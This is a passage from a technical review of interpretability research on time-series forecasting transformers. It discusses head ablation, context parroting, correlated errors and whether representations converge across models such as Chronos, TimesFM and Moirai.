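By this account, the original Chronos, which reads single values, should rely more on attention to build such features than the patch-based models do. The account can't explain the contrast between Chronos-Bolt and Toto, since both read patches. Ablation and probing also gave conflicting results in the single-value PatchTST. On one dataset, removing the MLPs raised its error by 41.4 percent, while removing attention raised it by 5.8 percent.

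Kim and Kim also show that a trained model can depend on a component that the task hardly requires. Removing attention from a trained PatchTST raised its average squared error by 14.4 percent, but a PatchTST trained without attention from the start was only 2.0 percent worse than the full model. Two forecasters could therefore solve the same problem with different components, and ablation would show which components each one depends on, not which ones the task requires.

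### Attention as kernel regression

Bao and colleagues explain some of what attention heads do by comparing them to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a value by averaging past values, with more weight on those from similar situations. An attention head scores a past position by the dot product of its key $k_i$ with the current query $q$, and

$$q\cdot k_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|q\|^2 + \|k_i\|^2 - \|q-k_i\|^2\right).$$

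The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every position, so the softmax cancels it. If all keys have the same length, $\|k_i\|^2$ cancels too, and the weights become

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|q-k_i\|^2/2\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|q-k_j\|^2/2\tau\right)}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{d_k}.$$

This is a Gaussian kernel, and $\tau$ controls its width. Suppose the office building has three earlier mornings at squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 from the present one, followed by readings of 300, 200 and 100 kilowatts. With $\tau = 0.25$, the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, and the prediction is 288 kilowatts, close to the best match's 300. With $\tau = 4$, the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.24, and the prediction is 216 kilowatts, close to the overall average of 200. Bao and colleagues call heads with a small $\tau$ sharp and heads with a large $\tau$ diffuse.

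In a real model, $\tau$ is fixed and keys differ in length, so sharpness has to come from the learned weights. The score can be written as $h_q^{\top} M h_i$, where $h_q$ and $h_i$ are the vectors at the current and past positions and $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The kernel has a width of $1/\sqrt{\sigma_j}$ along each of $M$'s principal directions, where $\sigma_j$ is that direction's singular value, so large singular values make a head sharp. The attention weights also contain a factor that favors some past positions regardless of the query, and the matrices alone do not determine its size.

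If the best match outscores every other position by at least $\gamma$, the other $C-1$ positions together receive at most $(C-1)e^{-\gamma}$ of the attention weight. For Chronos's 512 tokens and a margin of 10, this bound is about 2 percent. When the forecast moves forward one step, the best match usually does too, so a head that concentrates its weight on the best match can copy the earlier pattern one value at a time.

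### Choosing heads by stable rank

To decide which heads to remove, Bao and colleagues ranked those in each layer by the stable rank of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. For a matrix $A$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$,

$$\mathrm{sr}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Compare two matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

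Both have an ordinary rank of 2, but the stable rank of $A$ is $101/100 = 1.01$ and that of $B$ is $50/25 = 2$. A head like $A$ compares positions almost entirely along one direction. Bao and colleagues suggest that such heads tend to be specialized, while heads with a high stable rank may do little more than smooth, so they expected to remove those first.

The layers that were easiest to remove whole also needed the fewest heads to keep the model's error within 1 percent of the original. Removing the same number of heads from TimesFM-2.5, but choosing them at random, destroyed the structure of its forecasts in the examples shown.

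Stable rank is still a rough guide. Dividing every entry of $A$ by 100 leaves its stable rank at 1.01 but makes all its scores 100 times smaller, so a very sharp head and a nearly uniform one can have the same stable rank. Many of the most removable layers did better when high-ranking heads were removed first, but others did better in the opposite order. Bao and colleagues also used the GIFT-Eval test set to decide how many heads each layer could lose, which gave their selection an advantage over the random one.

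Differences in the number of attention heads can also complicate comparisons of rank between models. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) reports that, among Chronos models of the same width, those with more heads have attention matrices of higher numerical rank, a related measure. A difference in rank between TimesFM-2.5, which has 16 heads per layer, and Toto, which has 12, could partly reflect their head counts.

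### Context parroting

The clearest candidate for a shared mechanism is context parroting, in which a model finds an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest one and copies what came next. Zhang and Gilpin first reported it for Chronos in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024). They then turned it into a forecasting method of its own, as Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe:

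1. Take the last $D$ values of the series.
2. Find the earlier stretch of $D$ values closest to them.
3. Copy the values that followed that stretch, repeating them if the forecast has to be longer.

On 135 simulated chaotic systems, this method forecast more accurately than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai 2.0. The table gives mean absolute errors over 50 steps on four other scientific tasks.

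| Task | Parroting | Chronos | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM-2.0 | Time-MoE | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.567 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.382 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.752 | 0.723 | 0.799 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.961 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.004 |

Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos often copies from its context, while TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tend to underestimate oscillations and settle toward the mean. They attribute the difference largely to the training loss. Suppose a series is equally likely to jump to +1 or −1. A model trained on squared error does best by forecasting 0, even though the series never jumps to 0. Chronos is trained with cross-entropy loss, so it does best by assigning half the probability to each outcome, and each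 sampled forecast is then either +1 or −1. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also links averaging to continuous losses.

The loss alone can't explain the differences between models. Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt both take patches as input and predict quantiles, but on the coupled oscillators Moirai 2.0 matched the parroting method's accuracy and Chronos-Bolt did far worse. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that Moirai 2.0 copies, though. Even Chronos does more than copy, because it beats the parroting method when the context is short, perhaps by continuing local trends.

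Varying the context length can test whether a model forecasts by copying. A longer context contains closer matches, so copying becomes more accurate. Zhang and Gilpin show that the parroting method's one-step error shrinks roughly as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits. With $d = 2$, four times the context halves the error. A model that forecasts mainly by copying should improve at about the same rate, up to its maximum context length.

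### Which heads do the copying

The strongest evidence about individual heads comes from the base version of the original Chronos. Bao and colleagues removed the 32 percent of its heads with the most diffuse attention, and the model kept copying from its context. Removing one sharp head, head 10 in layer 4, made forecasts of a monthly series and a chaotic system fail. But removing a single sharp head did not change a forecast of daily solar data that had settled at the mean. These results are some evidence that sharp heads matter specifically for copying, but they come from only a few example forecasts.

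In language models, researchers attribute copying to induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Bao and colleagues looked for induction heads in Chronos using repeated sequences of random tokens. Of its 144 heads, 12 behaved like induction heads and 10 were sharp, but only two were both. An overlap of at least two would occur by chance about one time in five. Most of the sharp heads therefore seem to copy in a way that the standard test doesn't detect.

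Chronos-Bolt appears to work differently. Bao and colleagues examined the small version's attention maps on one window from the Lorenz system. Many of the heads with sharp attention focused on a fixed position in the context or on a special token at the end, while the heads whose attention moved along an earlier pattern were more diffuse. Removing one of these diffuse parroting heads, in layer 3, was among the most damaging removals, whereas several sharp heads could be removed with little effect. The model copied the context poorly and instead repeated a pattern from its own output with high confidence. Even two models from the same developer may therefore not have matching copying heads.

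The evidence for the other models is less specific. Bao and colleagues show example forecasts from TimesFM-2.5 and Toto that survive the removal of many heads, but they do not identify a head that either model uses for copying. For Moirai, they report benchmark errors, which a few datasets dominate.

They also discuss seasonality bias, the tendency to forecast a single repeating frequency even when the series does not justify one. They attribute it to the interaction between the series and choices such as patch size, rather than to the training data, and treat settling at the mean as a special case. In TimesFM-2.5, strongly seasonal forecasts stayed seasonal after 51 percent of all heads and two MLPs were removed. The remaining parts can therefore produce a cycle, but this result does not identify which heads cause the bias. The direct evidence linking particular heads to seasonality again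 comes from Chronos.

### Redundant middle layers in language models

Bao and colleagues call these redundancies universal in their title, but they studied only five models from four families, all transformers. Transformers trained on text show much the same pattern. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in eight language models, which kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy without further training. Models with more layers were more robust. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that many deep layers of language models, though not the very last, can be removed with little loss in performance on question-answering tests. The review of intervention studies cites work that removed 70 to 90 percent of the attention heads in BERT, a language model, with minimal loss.

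Depth may therefore explain much of the pattern in forecasting models, as it may for the similar layers that Wiliński and colleagues pruned. The first and last layers would matter in any transformer, because the first has to turn raw input into a usable form and the last has to prepare the output.

Language models also differ in which layers they can spare. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) found that redundancy is concentrated in one region in some architectures and spread across the network in others. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned language models and found that the best layers to remove were scattered when nothing replaced them but formed one continuous block when a linear map did. Comparisons of which layers two forecasting models can spare should therefore use the same removal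 and replacement procedure for both.

### Shared forecasting errors

Two models that make the same mistakes may share a mechanism, or the mistakes may have a simpler cause. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) gave models increasingly long stretches of ten very long series. No model's overall score improved beyond the context length it was trained on, and eight of nine architectures got worse. The Toto family declined most slowly among the attention-based models, possibly because of how it encodes position. A common limit on training could produce this failure at longer contexts, whatever features the models have.

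Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for shared biases in Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. They generated series from six formulas, changing one parameter at a time while keeping the noise the same. They used six values of each parameter, with 50 noise sequences for each. Each model received 200 values and forecast the next 200, and the researchers estimated the parameter from both the input and the forecast.

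| Pattern | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Preserves the drift | Underestimates the drift |
| Dependence on the previous value | Nearly flat forecast; persistence too high | Nearly flat forecast; persistence too high |
| Sine wave | Preserves the wavelength | Preserves the wavelength |
| Trend that reverses at fixed intervals | Fails at intervals of 50 steps or more | Fails at intervals of 25 steps or more |
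| Build-up and sudden release | Mostly preserves the threshold | Smooths the pattern at higher thresholds |
| Long-range dependence | Too smooth | Too smooth, by a larger margin |

Jander and colleagues conclude that both models overestimate persistence, and suggest that training data dominated by trends and cycles may be responsible. But a nearly flat forecast is often correct. If each value keeps 60 percent of the previous value's deviation from the mean, less than 1 percent of today's deviation remains after ten steps, so the best single forecast from then on is close to the mean. Estimating persistence from that flat stretch mostly measures small fluctuations in the model's output. A good forecast of a jagged series is also smoother than the series, because it averages over possible futures. When Yang and colleagues measured how forecasts respond to changes in persistence, both models'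 forecasts changed by roughly 80 percent of the correct amount.

The reversing trend is better evidence of a common weakness, though the two models fail at different points. The failures may also be due to too little information, because a window of 200 steps contains only two full cycles when the trend reverses every 50 steps. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the interval's length from that of the number of reversals the model sees. The build-up pattern has a similar problem. At the paper's growth rate of about 0.24 per step, a series starting from zero would take more than 200 steps to reach a threshold of 50, so the input should contain no release.

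Forecasting models make very similar errors on real data. In *Nexus*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared six zero-shot models on weather, electricity, share prices and commodity prices. The average correlation between two models' signed errors ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across domains. One of the six, TiRex, is recurrent, so the similarity isn't limited to transformers. Das and colleagues attribute it to all the models extrapolating the same history.

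Such correlations don't require the models to have anything else in common. Suppose each model's error is the sum of an unpredictable part, which is the same for every forecaster, and a mistake of its own. If the unpredictable part has variance $\sigma_n^2$ and the models' own mistakes are unrelated, each with variance $\sigma_m^2$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_m^2}.$$

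With variances of 9 and 1, it is 0.9 even though the mistakes are entirely independent.

Forecasting errors also correlate highly between foundation models and other models. On intensive-care records, *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two zero-shot foundation models, and of 0.92 to 0.93 between their errors and those of PatchTST. Artificial series allow a stricter comparison, because researchers know the best possible forecast and can subtract it from each model's forecast. The difference is the model's own error, and a correlation between two models' differences would be much better evidence that they go wrong in the same way.

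## The argument that representations converge, applied to time series

Nobody has yet matched the features of Chronos with those of TimesFM or Toto, but there is a general argument that they should match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the networks gradually learn to model the objects that cast them.

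The argument has five steps:

1. All the data that networks train on come from one underlying reality.
2. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are adequate for all of them.
3. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these representations.
4. Training favors simple solutions, so large networks don't end up with needlessly complicated alternatives.
5. Capable networks therefore develop similar representations, whatever their design.

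Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. Better language models also matched image models more closely, although the overlap between nearest neighbors reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealized world. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of sensor records them through a one-to-one function. A network learns to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments or from unrelated ones. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of its vectors for observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ becomes

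$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of drawing the two as a nearby pair and $c$ is a constant. If each observation has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.02, the logarithm is $\log 2$, or 0.69. A one-to-one function relabels events without changing their probabilities. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would therefore have the same dot products for the same events, apart from the constant.

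This derivation does not apply directly to forecasting models, because they train on forecast error instead of pairs of observations and their inputs are not one-to-one records of the world. Standardization, for example, discards a series' level and scale. Forecasting models are an easier case in one respect, because two of them can receive the same series, whereas Huh and colleagues had to explain why pictures and words would lead to the same representation.

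### One reality or a stock of common patterns

The argument requires a closer connection between traffic, heartbeats and share prices than belonging to the same physical world. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes the premise as a single hidden space, with a separate generator that turns its points into each kind of observation. A photograph of a car and its caption fit this description because the same car is behind both. Heart monitor records and stock exchange records have no such object in common. They share only statistical forms, such as trends, cycles and autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own earlier values).

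For forecasting, those forms may be all that matters. For a mean-reverting series with average $\mu$ and persistence $\rho$, the best forecast $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{x}_{t+k} = \mu + \rho^k (x_t - \mu),$$

whether $x$ is a river's flow or a patient's blood pressure. Training doesn't reward a network for telling the two apart.

Ansari and colleagues trained a version of Chronos-2 only on synthetic series, which don't measure anything in the real world. It was nearly as accurate as the standard version, which was trained on real series too. If its features turned out to match those of a model trained only on real series, that would be good evidence that the models converge, but on common patterns rather than on reality.

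Some time series have causes in common. Traffic, electricity demand and web visits all follow the working day, so a model might gain from representing the working day itself. Similarity scores can't show whether it does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the convergence hypothesis in general, arguing that scores based on covariance cannot show what a representation is about. For example, a feature that is active on every daily cycle in hourly data might represent the working day, or any pattern that repeats every 24 steps. Two models that share the feature could get the same score in either case.

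*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data align, but rejects the further claim by Huh and colleagues that the networks' representations converge to reality. They describe reality as a sequence of events with a probability distribution. The paper objects that this is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Whichever side is right, a feature for 24-step repetition that recurred in every model would be just as useful to interpretability researchers.

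### Does accurate forecasting force one representation?

The second step of the argument is true as far as it goes. Any representation that is adequate for ten tasks is also adequate for three of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of candidates. But the set can stay very large. Suppose a network turns an activation $h$ into the forecast $g(h)$. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and undoing this in the next layer changes nothing in the output:

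$$g\big(A^{-1}(Ah)\big) = g(h)$$

If $A$ stretches the trend direction tenfold, it turns Model A from the four-series example into Model C, and the CKA between the two models is only 0.714. Accuracy on any number of tasks therefore constrains which information a network keeps, but not the geometry of its representations. If networks also converge in geometry, the cause must be something in how they train, which the third and fourth steps address.

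Those steps are hard to apply to forecasting. Qiu and colleagues found that larger forecasting models are often no more accurate than smaller ones, so size is a poor measure of how close a model is to an optimum. The simplest solution also depends on the model's design, such as whether it reads patches or single values. Copying an earlier stretch of the series and settling at the mean are both simple strategies, and different models tend to use different ones.

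Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks well, because a special-purpose system may rely on shortcuts. A forecasting model performs one task on many kinds of data, so it could count as general or special-purpose. Context parroting is one such shortcut, since it can forecast a chaotic system accurately without representing the system's rules.

The closest experiment on whether prediction leads networks to similar representations used world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its recent states and a chosen action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. The predictors were all transformers of the same design, but each received images through a different frozen encoder. Li and colleagues measured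 how much the nearest neighbors in each predictor's representations overlapped with those in a reference predictor that planned well.

After one pass through the training data, the overlap between predictors was usually lower than the overlap between their encoders. By the tenth pass, it had often risen again. Training on prediction itself seems to have made the predictors more alike, because they did not simply become more like their own encoders over this period.

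The exception was the predictor that received images through ResNet, a convolutional network. It stayed far from the reference in every environment. It also planned worst in four of the five, which would fit the idea that only capable models converge. But in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three predictors closely aligned with the reference (72 to 74 percent). Some of the small forecasting networks studied by Kucukahmetler and colleagues were similarly accurate despite low alignment.

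### The direct test on time series

Yashwante and Yu (2026), in *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, tested the hypothesis directly on time series. They represented each series as numbers, as a line plot and as text. Chronos, TimesFM, MOMENT or Moirai encoded the numbers, and separately trained image and language models encoded the plots and text. Before any joint training, the vectors for the same series were about 90 degrees apart in all four datasets. Yashwante and Yu conclude that such encoders do not converge on their own.

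The measurements don't support that conclusion. Yashwante and Yu used the angle and the cosine between raw vectors, which depend on each network's arbitrary choice of axes. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about 2 degrees of perpendicular, so even vectors from a network and a randomly rotated copy of it would appear nearly perpendicular.

The appendix that reports these angles also does not explain how to take a cosine between vectors of different widths. Yashwante and Yu use CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest neighbors, which would have avoided this problem, but report them only after aligning the encoders, so how much geometry the encoders share before alignment remains unknown.

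To align the encoders, Yashwante and Yu left them frozen and trained a small projection network on top of each. They trained mainly on 16,000 series from CaTS, a collection that covers 11 subjects such as air quality and retail sales. For a batch of $N$ series, with $z_x^{(i)}$ and $z_y^{(i)}$ the projected vectors of series $i$ in two of its forms, the loss in one direction is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(z_x^{(i)}\cdot z_y^{(i)}/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(z_x^{(i)}\cdot z_y^{(j)}/\tau\big)}$$

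where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as each series moves closer to its own plot or caption than to those of the other series.

On new series, this worked well by some measures and poorly by others. Over 34 combinations of encoders, CKA ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 between series and plots and from 0.52 to 0.75 between series and captions. The overlap between five nearest neighbors was much lower, at 0.04 to 0.22 for plots and 0.06 to 0.15 for captions, though chance is about 0.0025. In the five combinations for which Yashwante and Yu compare datasets, the closest match to a series was its own plot (or the reverse) 2 to 7 percent of the time on CaTS and 20 to 31 percent of the time on a collection of electrocardiograms with about 4,000 test records.

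The frozen forecasting models retain enough information for a trained map to find the right plot far more often than chance. This is closer to a stitching result than to evidence of convergence. A plot is an exact drawing of the series, so even an encoder with random weights might do fairly well if it preserved its input, and Yashwante and Yu report no such control. Alignment did improve with model size, but more than doubling the information in the training captions made almost no difference.

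Yashwante and Yu never compare forecasting models with each other, but their full results allow an indirect comparison. In seven cases, Moirai and another forecasting model were paired with the same image and language models. The table gives the overlap between nearest neighbors after alignment.

| Image and language models | Forecasting model | Overlap with plots | Overlap with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
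| DINOv2-Base, T5-Small | Chronos-Base | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| | Moirai-Base | 0.042 | 0.077 |
| SigLIP2-Base, E5-Base | MOMENT-Base | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| | Moirai-Base | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| ViT-Base, Qwen3-Embedding (596M) | TimesFM (200M) | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| | Moirai-Base | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| DINOv2-Giant, T5 (3B) | Chronos-Large | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| | Moirai-Large | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| ViT-Huge, Qwen3-Embedding (4B) | TimesFM (500M) | 0.130 | 0.109 |
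| | Moirai-Large | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| EVA-CLIP (8B), Mistral-Nemo (12B) | TimesFM (500M) | 0.132 | 0.116 |
| | Moirai-Large | 0.065 | 0.128 |
| SigLIP, E5-Mistral (7B) | MOMENT-Large | 0.178 | 0.105 |
| | Moirai-Large | 0.164 | 0.122 |

Each time, Moirai matched the plots less well than the other model did. With captions, Moirai did better in three cases, worse in two and about the same in two. Yashwante and Yu point out that series aligned more closely with captions than with plots in only a few combinations, all of them with Moirai. They suggest that Moirai may encode more abstract properties of a series. The projections for all three forms train together, so improving the alignment of one pair can worsen that of another, and the size of the difference depends on which models the forecasting model is paired with. Still, if the four forecasting models had converged on one representation,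 replacing one with another should have made little difference.

### Galaxies and molecules

Other sciences are better suited to testing the hypothesis, because different instruments can observe the same object. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images and spectra of the same galaxies to eleven families of models, most of which had trained on everyday images. Linear probes recovered the galaxies' distance (as redshift), stellar mass and rate of star formation relative to mass. Probes were generally more accurate on larger models, with rank correlations between model size and accuracy of 0.51 for images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for images from a ground-based survey.

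Models that encoded these properties better were also more similar in which galaxies they placed near each other, even when one model received images and the other spectra. CKA showed no such trend. Borrell and colleagues had calibrated both scores against chance, so their result supports the claim by Gröger and colleagues that models converge on neighborhoods and not on overall geometry. However, increasing a model's size did not always help it encode the properties better. PaliGemma, a model for images and text, did not improve when its language part was enlarged and its image encoder stayed the same.

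*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for molecules, materials and proteins. The models differed in architecture, training task and input format, but their representations became more alike as their performance improved. This held for structures close to the training data, but on structures far from it, most models collapsed to representations that carried little information.

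Such a collapse could make two forecasting models look similar on unfamiliar series only because both fail to distinguish the series. Researchers should therefore also use probes to check that the activations still contain properties such as the period.

If models converge on physical reality, one that has learned the general rules of chemistry should still represent an unfamiliar molecule well. In forecasting, the counterpart of an unfamiliar molecule is a series from a field absent from both models' training data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones, so some drop in agreement on such series would be normal even among models that do converge.

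### Similar activations that do not transfer

If two models have converged, activations from one should be usable in the other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested this on four small and medium-sized language models, first training a network to convert one model's activations into another's. For the three pairs of decoders, the converted vector for a new question was closest to the correct vector among 20 candidates 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. For the one pair that included an encoder, the result was at chance.

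The second step was to insert the converted vector into the receiving model while it generated text. For one pair of decoders, the generated text was closest to the original question in 23 percent of 30 trials. This never happened when the vector came from a different question. For the other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the receiver, inserting the vector had no detectable effect, although the conversion had worked just as well.

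Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture. The comparison with the encoder supports this for the conversion step, but all the models in the second step were decoders, so something else may explain the failures there, such as model size or the choice of layer. The study is also small, and its one positive result barely reached statistical significance.

One of its controls is relevant to forecasting models. In the middle layers of the pair that included the encoder, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for the same models with random weights. The neighbor score was instead higher after training, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with about 0.05 before. A few very large activations in the trained models probably distorted CKA. If forecasting models have such activations too, a low CKA between them might be weak evidence that their features differ.

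### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, challenge the evidence that image and language models converge. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures and compared the ten nearest neighbors each model found for an example. With so few examples, two models can choose the same neighbors just because the pool contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept ten neighbors but enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large pool, an image model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

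The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbors at 1 percent of the pool as the pool grew. They infer that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the examples within each category differently. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbors out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so the local agreement that survived their calibration may itself be coarse.

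Koepke and colleagues also tested whether alignment with images kept rising as language models improved. The trend that Huh and colleagues had found did not continue for recent models on reasoning benchmarks, although it partly continued on simpler language tests.

Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. A caption leaves out much of what is in a picture, so they expected the information shared by caption and picture to limit alignment. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer captions. Alignment improved up to roughly 100 to 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between two image models.

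The most important result for forecasting may be that pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 when the pool grew to millions. Two forecasting models that receive the same series are more like these pairs than like an image model paired with a language model, so the collapse in overlap between images and text is no reason to expect their features to differ. But some of the pairs were two sizes of the same model, and part of the overlap may come from the shared input.

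### Predictions that would separate the two sides

Someone who expects convergence can accept that the geometry of forecasting models differs. Bangachev and colleagues propose that a model's activation for an input $x$ has the form

$$f(x) = A\,\big(Z(x)\odot M(x)\big) + \eta$$

where $Z(x)$ marks which of many possible attributes $x$ has and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attributes are the same for every model. What varies is the weight $M$ that a model gives each attribute, the direction in $A$ that represents it, and the noise $\eta$. Models A and C in the four-series example are much like this, with the same two features but different weights. Inputs with many attributes in common would then be neighbors in any good model, even if the overall geometry differed.

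Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features from image and language models often aligned better than the activations they came from. The best evidence for convergence among forecasting models comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that linear probes could recover the persistence of a mean-reverting series from all nine models they tested, but not from the series' raw values.

A skeptic would argue that every similarity found so far has a simpler explanation than convergence, since the models receive the same input, draw on the same archives, and are nearly all transformers. When researchers changed the architecture, as in the small networks trained on Lorenz-63, the geometry of the representations changed too, in some cases with little loss of accuracy. Models that encode the same trend equally well can also respond to it in opposite ways, which is hard to explain if they have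 all learned the same solution.

Several tests would give different results depending on who is right.

| Test | If capable models converge | If the similarity has other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare increasingly accurate forecasting models, with similar designs and equal overlap in training data | Similarity rises with accuracy, beyond that of untrained models | Similarity stays about the same |
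| Enlarge the pool of test windows from a thousand to a million | Models still agree on the ten nearest neighbors | They agree only on broad groups, such as hourly electricity demand |
| Use a field that neither model trained on | Features still match, and probes can still read the period and persistence | Matches disappear, or both models lose the information |
| Convert the trend direction of one model into another's activations | The second model's forecast tilts as the first one's does | The conversion fits well, but the forecast doesn't change as expected |

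Even if convergence passed all four tests, the models might share only a stock of patterns. To test the stronger claim about reality, researchers could use two sensors on the same system. One model would receive the electricity use of the office building and thousands of others, and another would receive their indoor temperatures over the same weeks. If both models represent the state of each building, they should agree on which buildings are alike more closely than the raw electricity and temperature readings do. If they represent only the shapes of the series, they should agree no more closely than the readings do.
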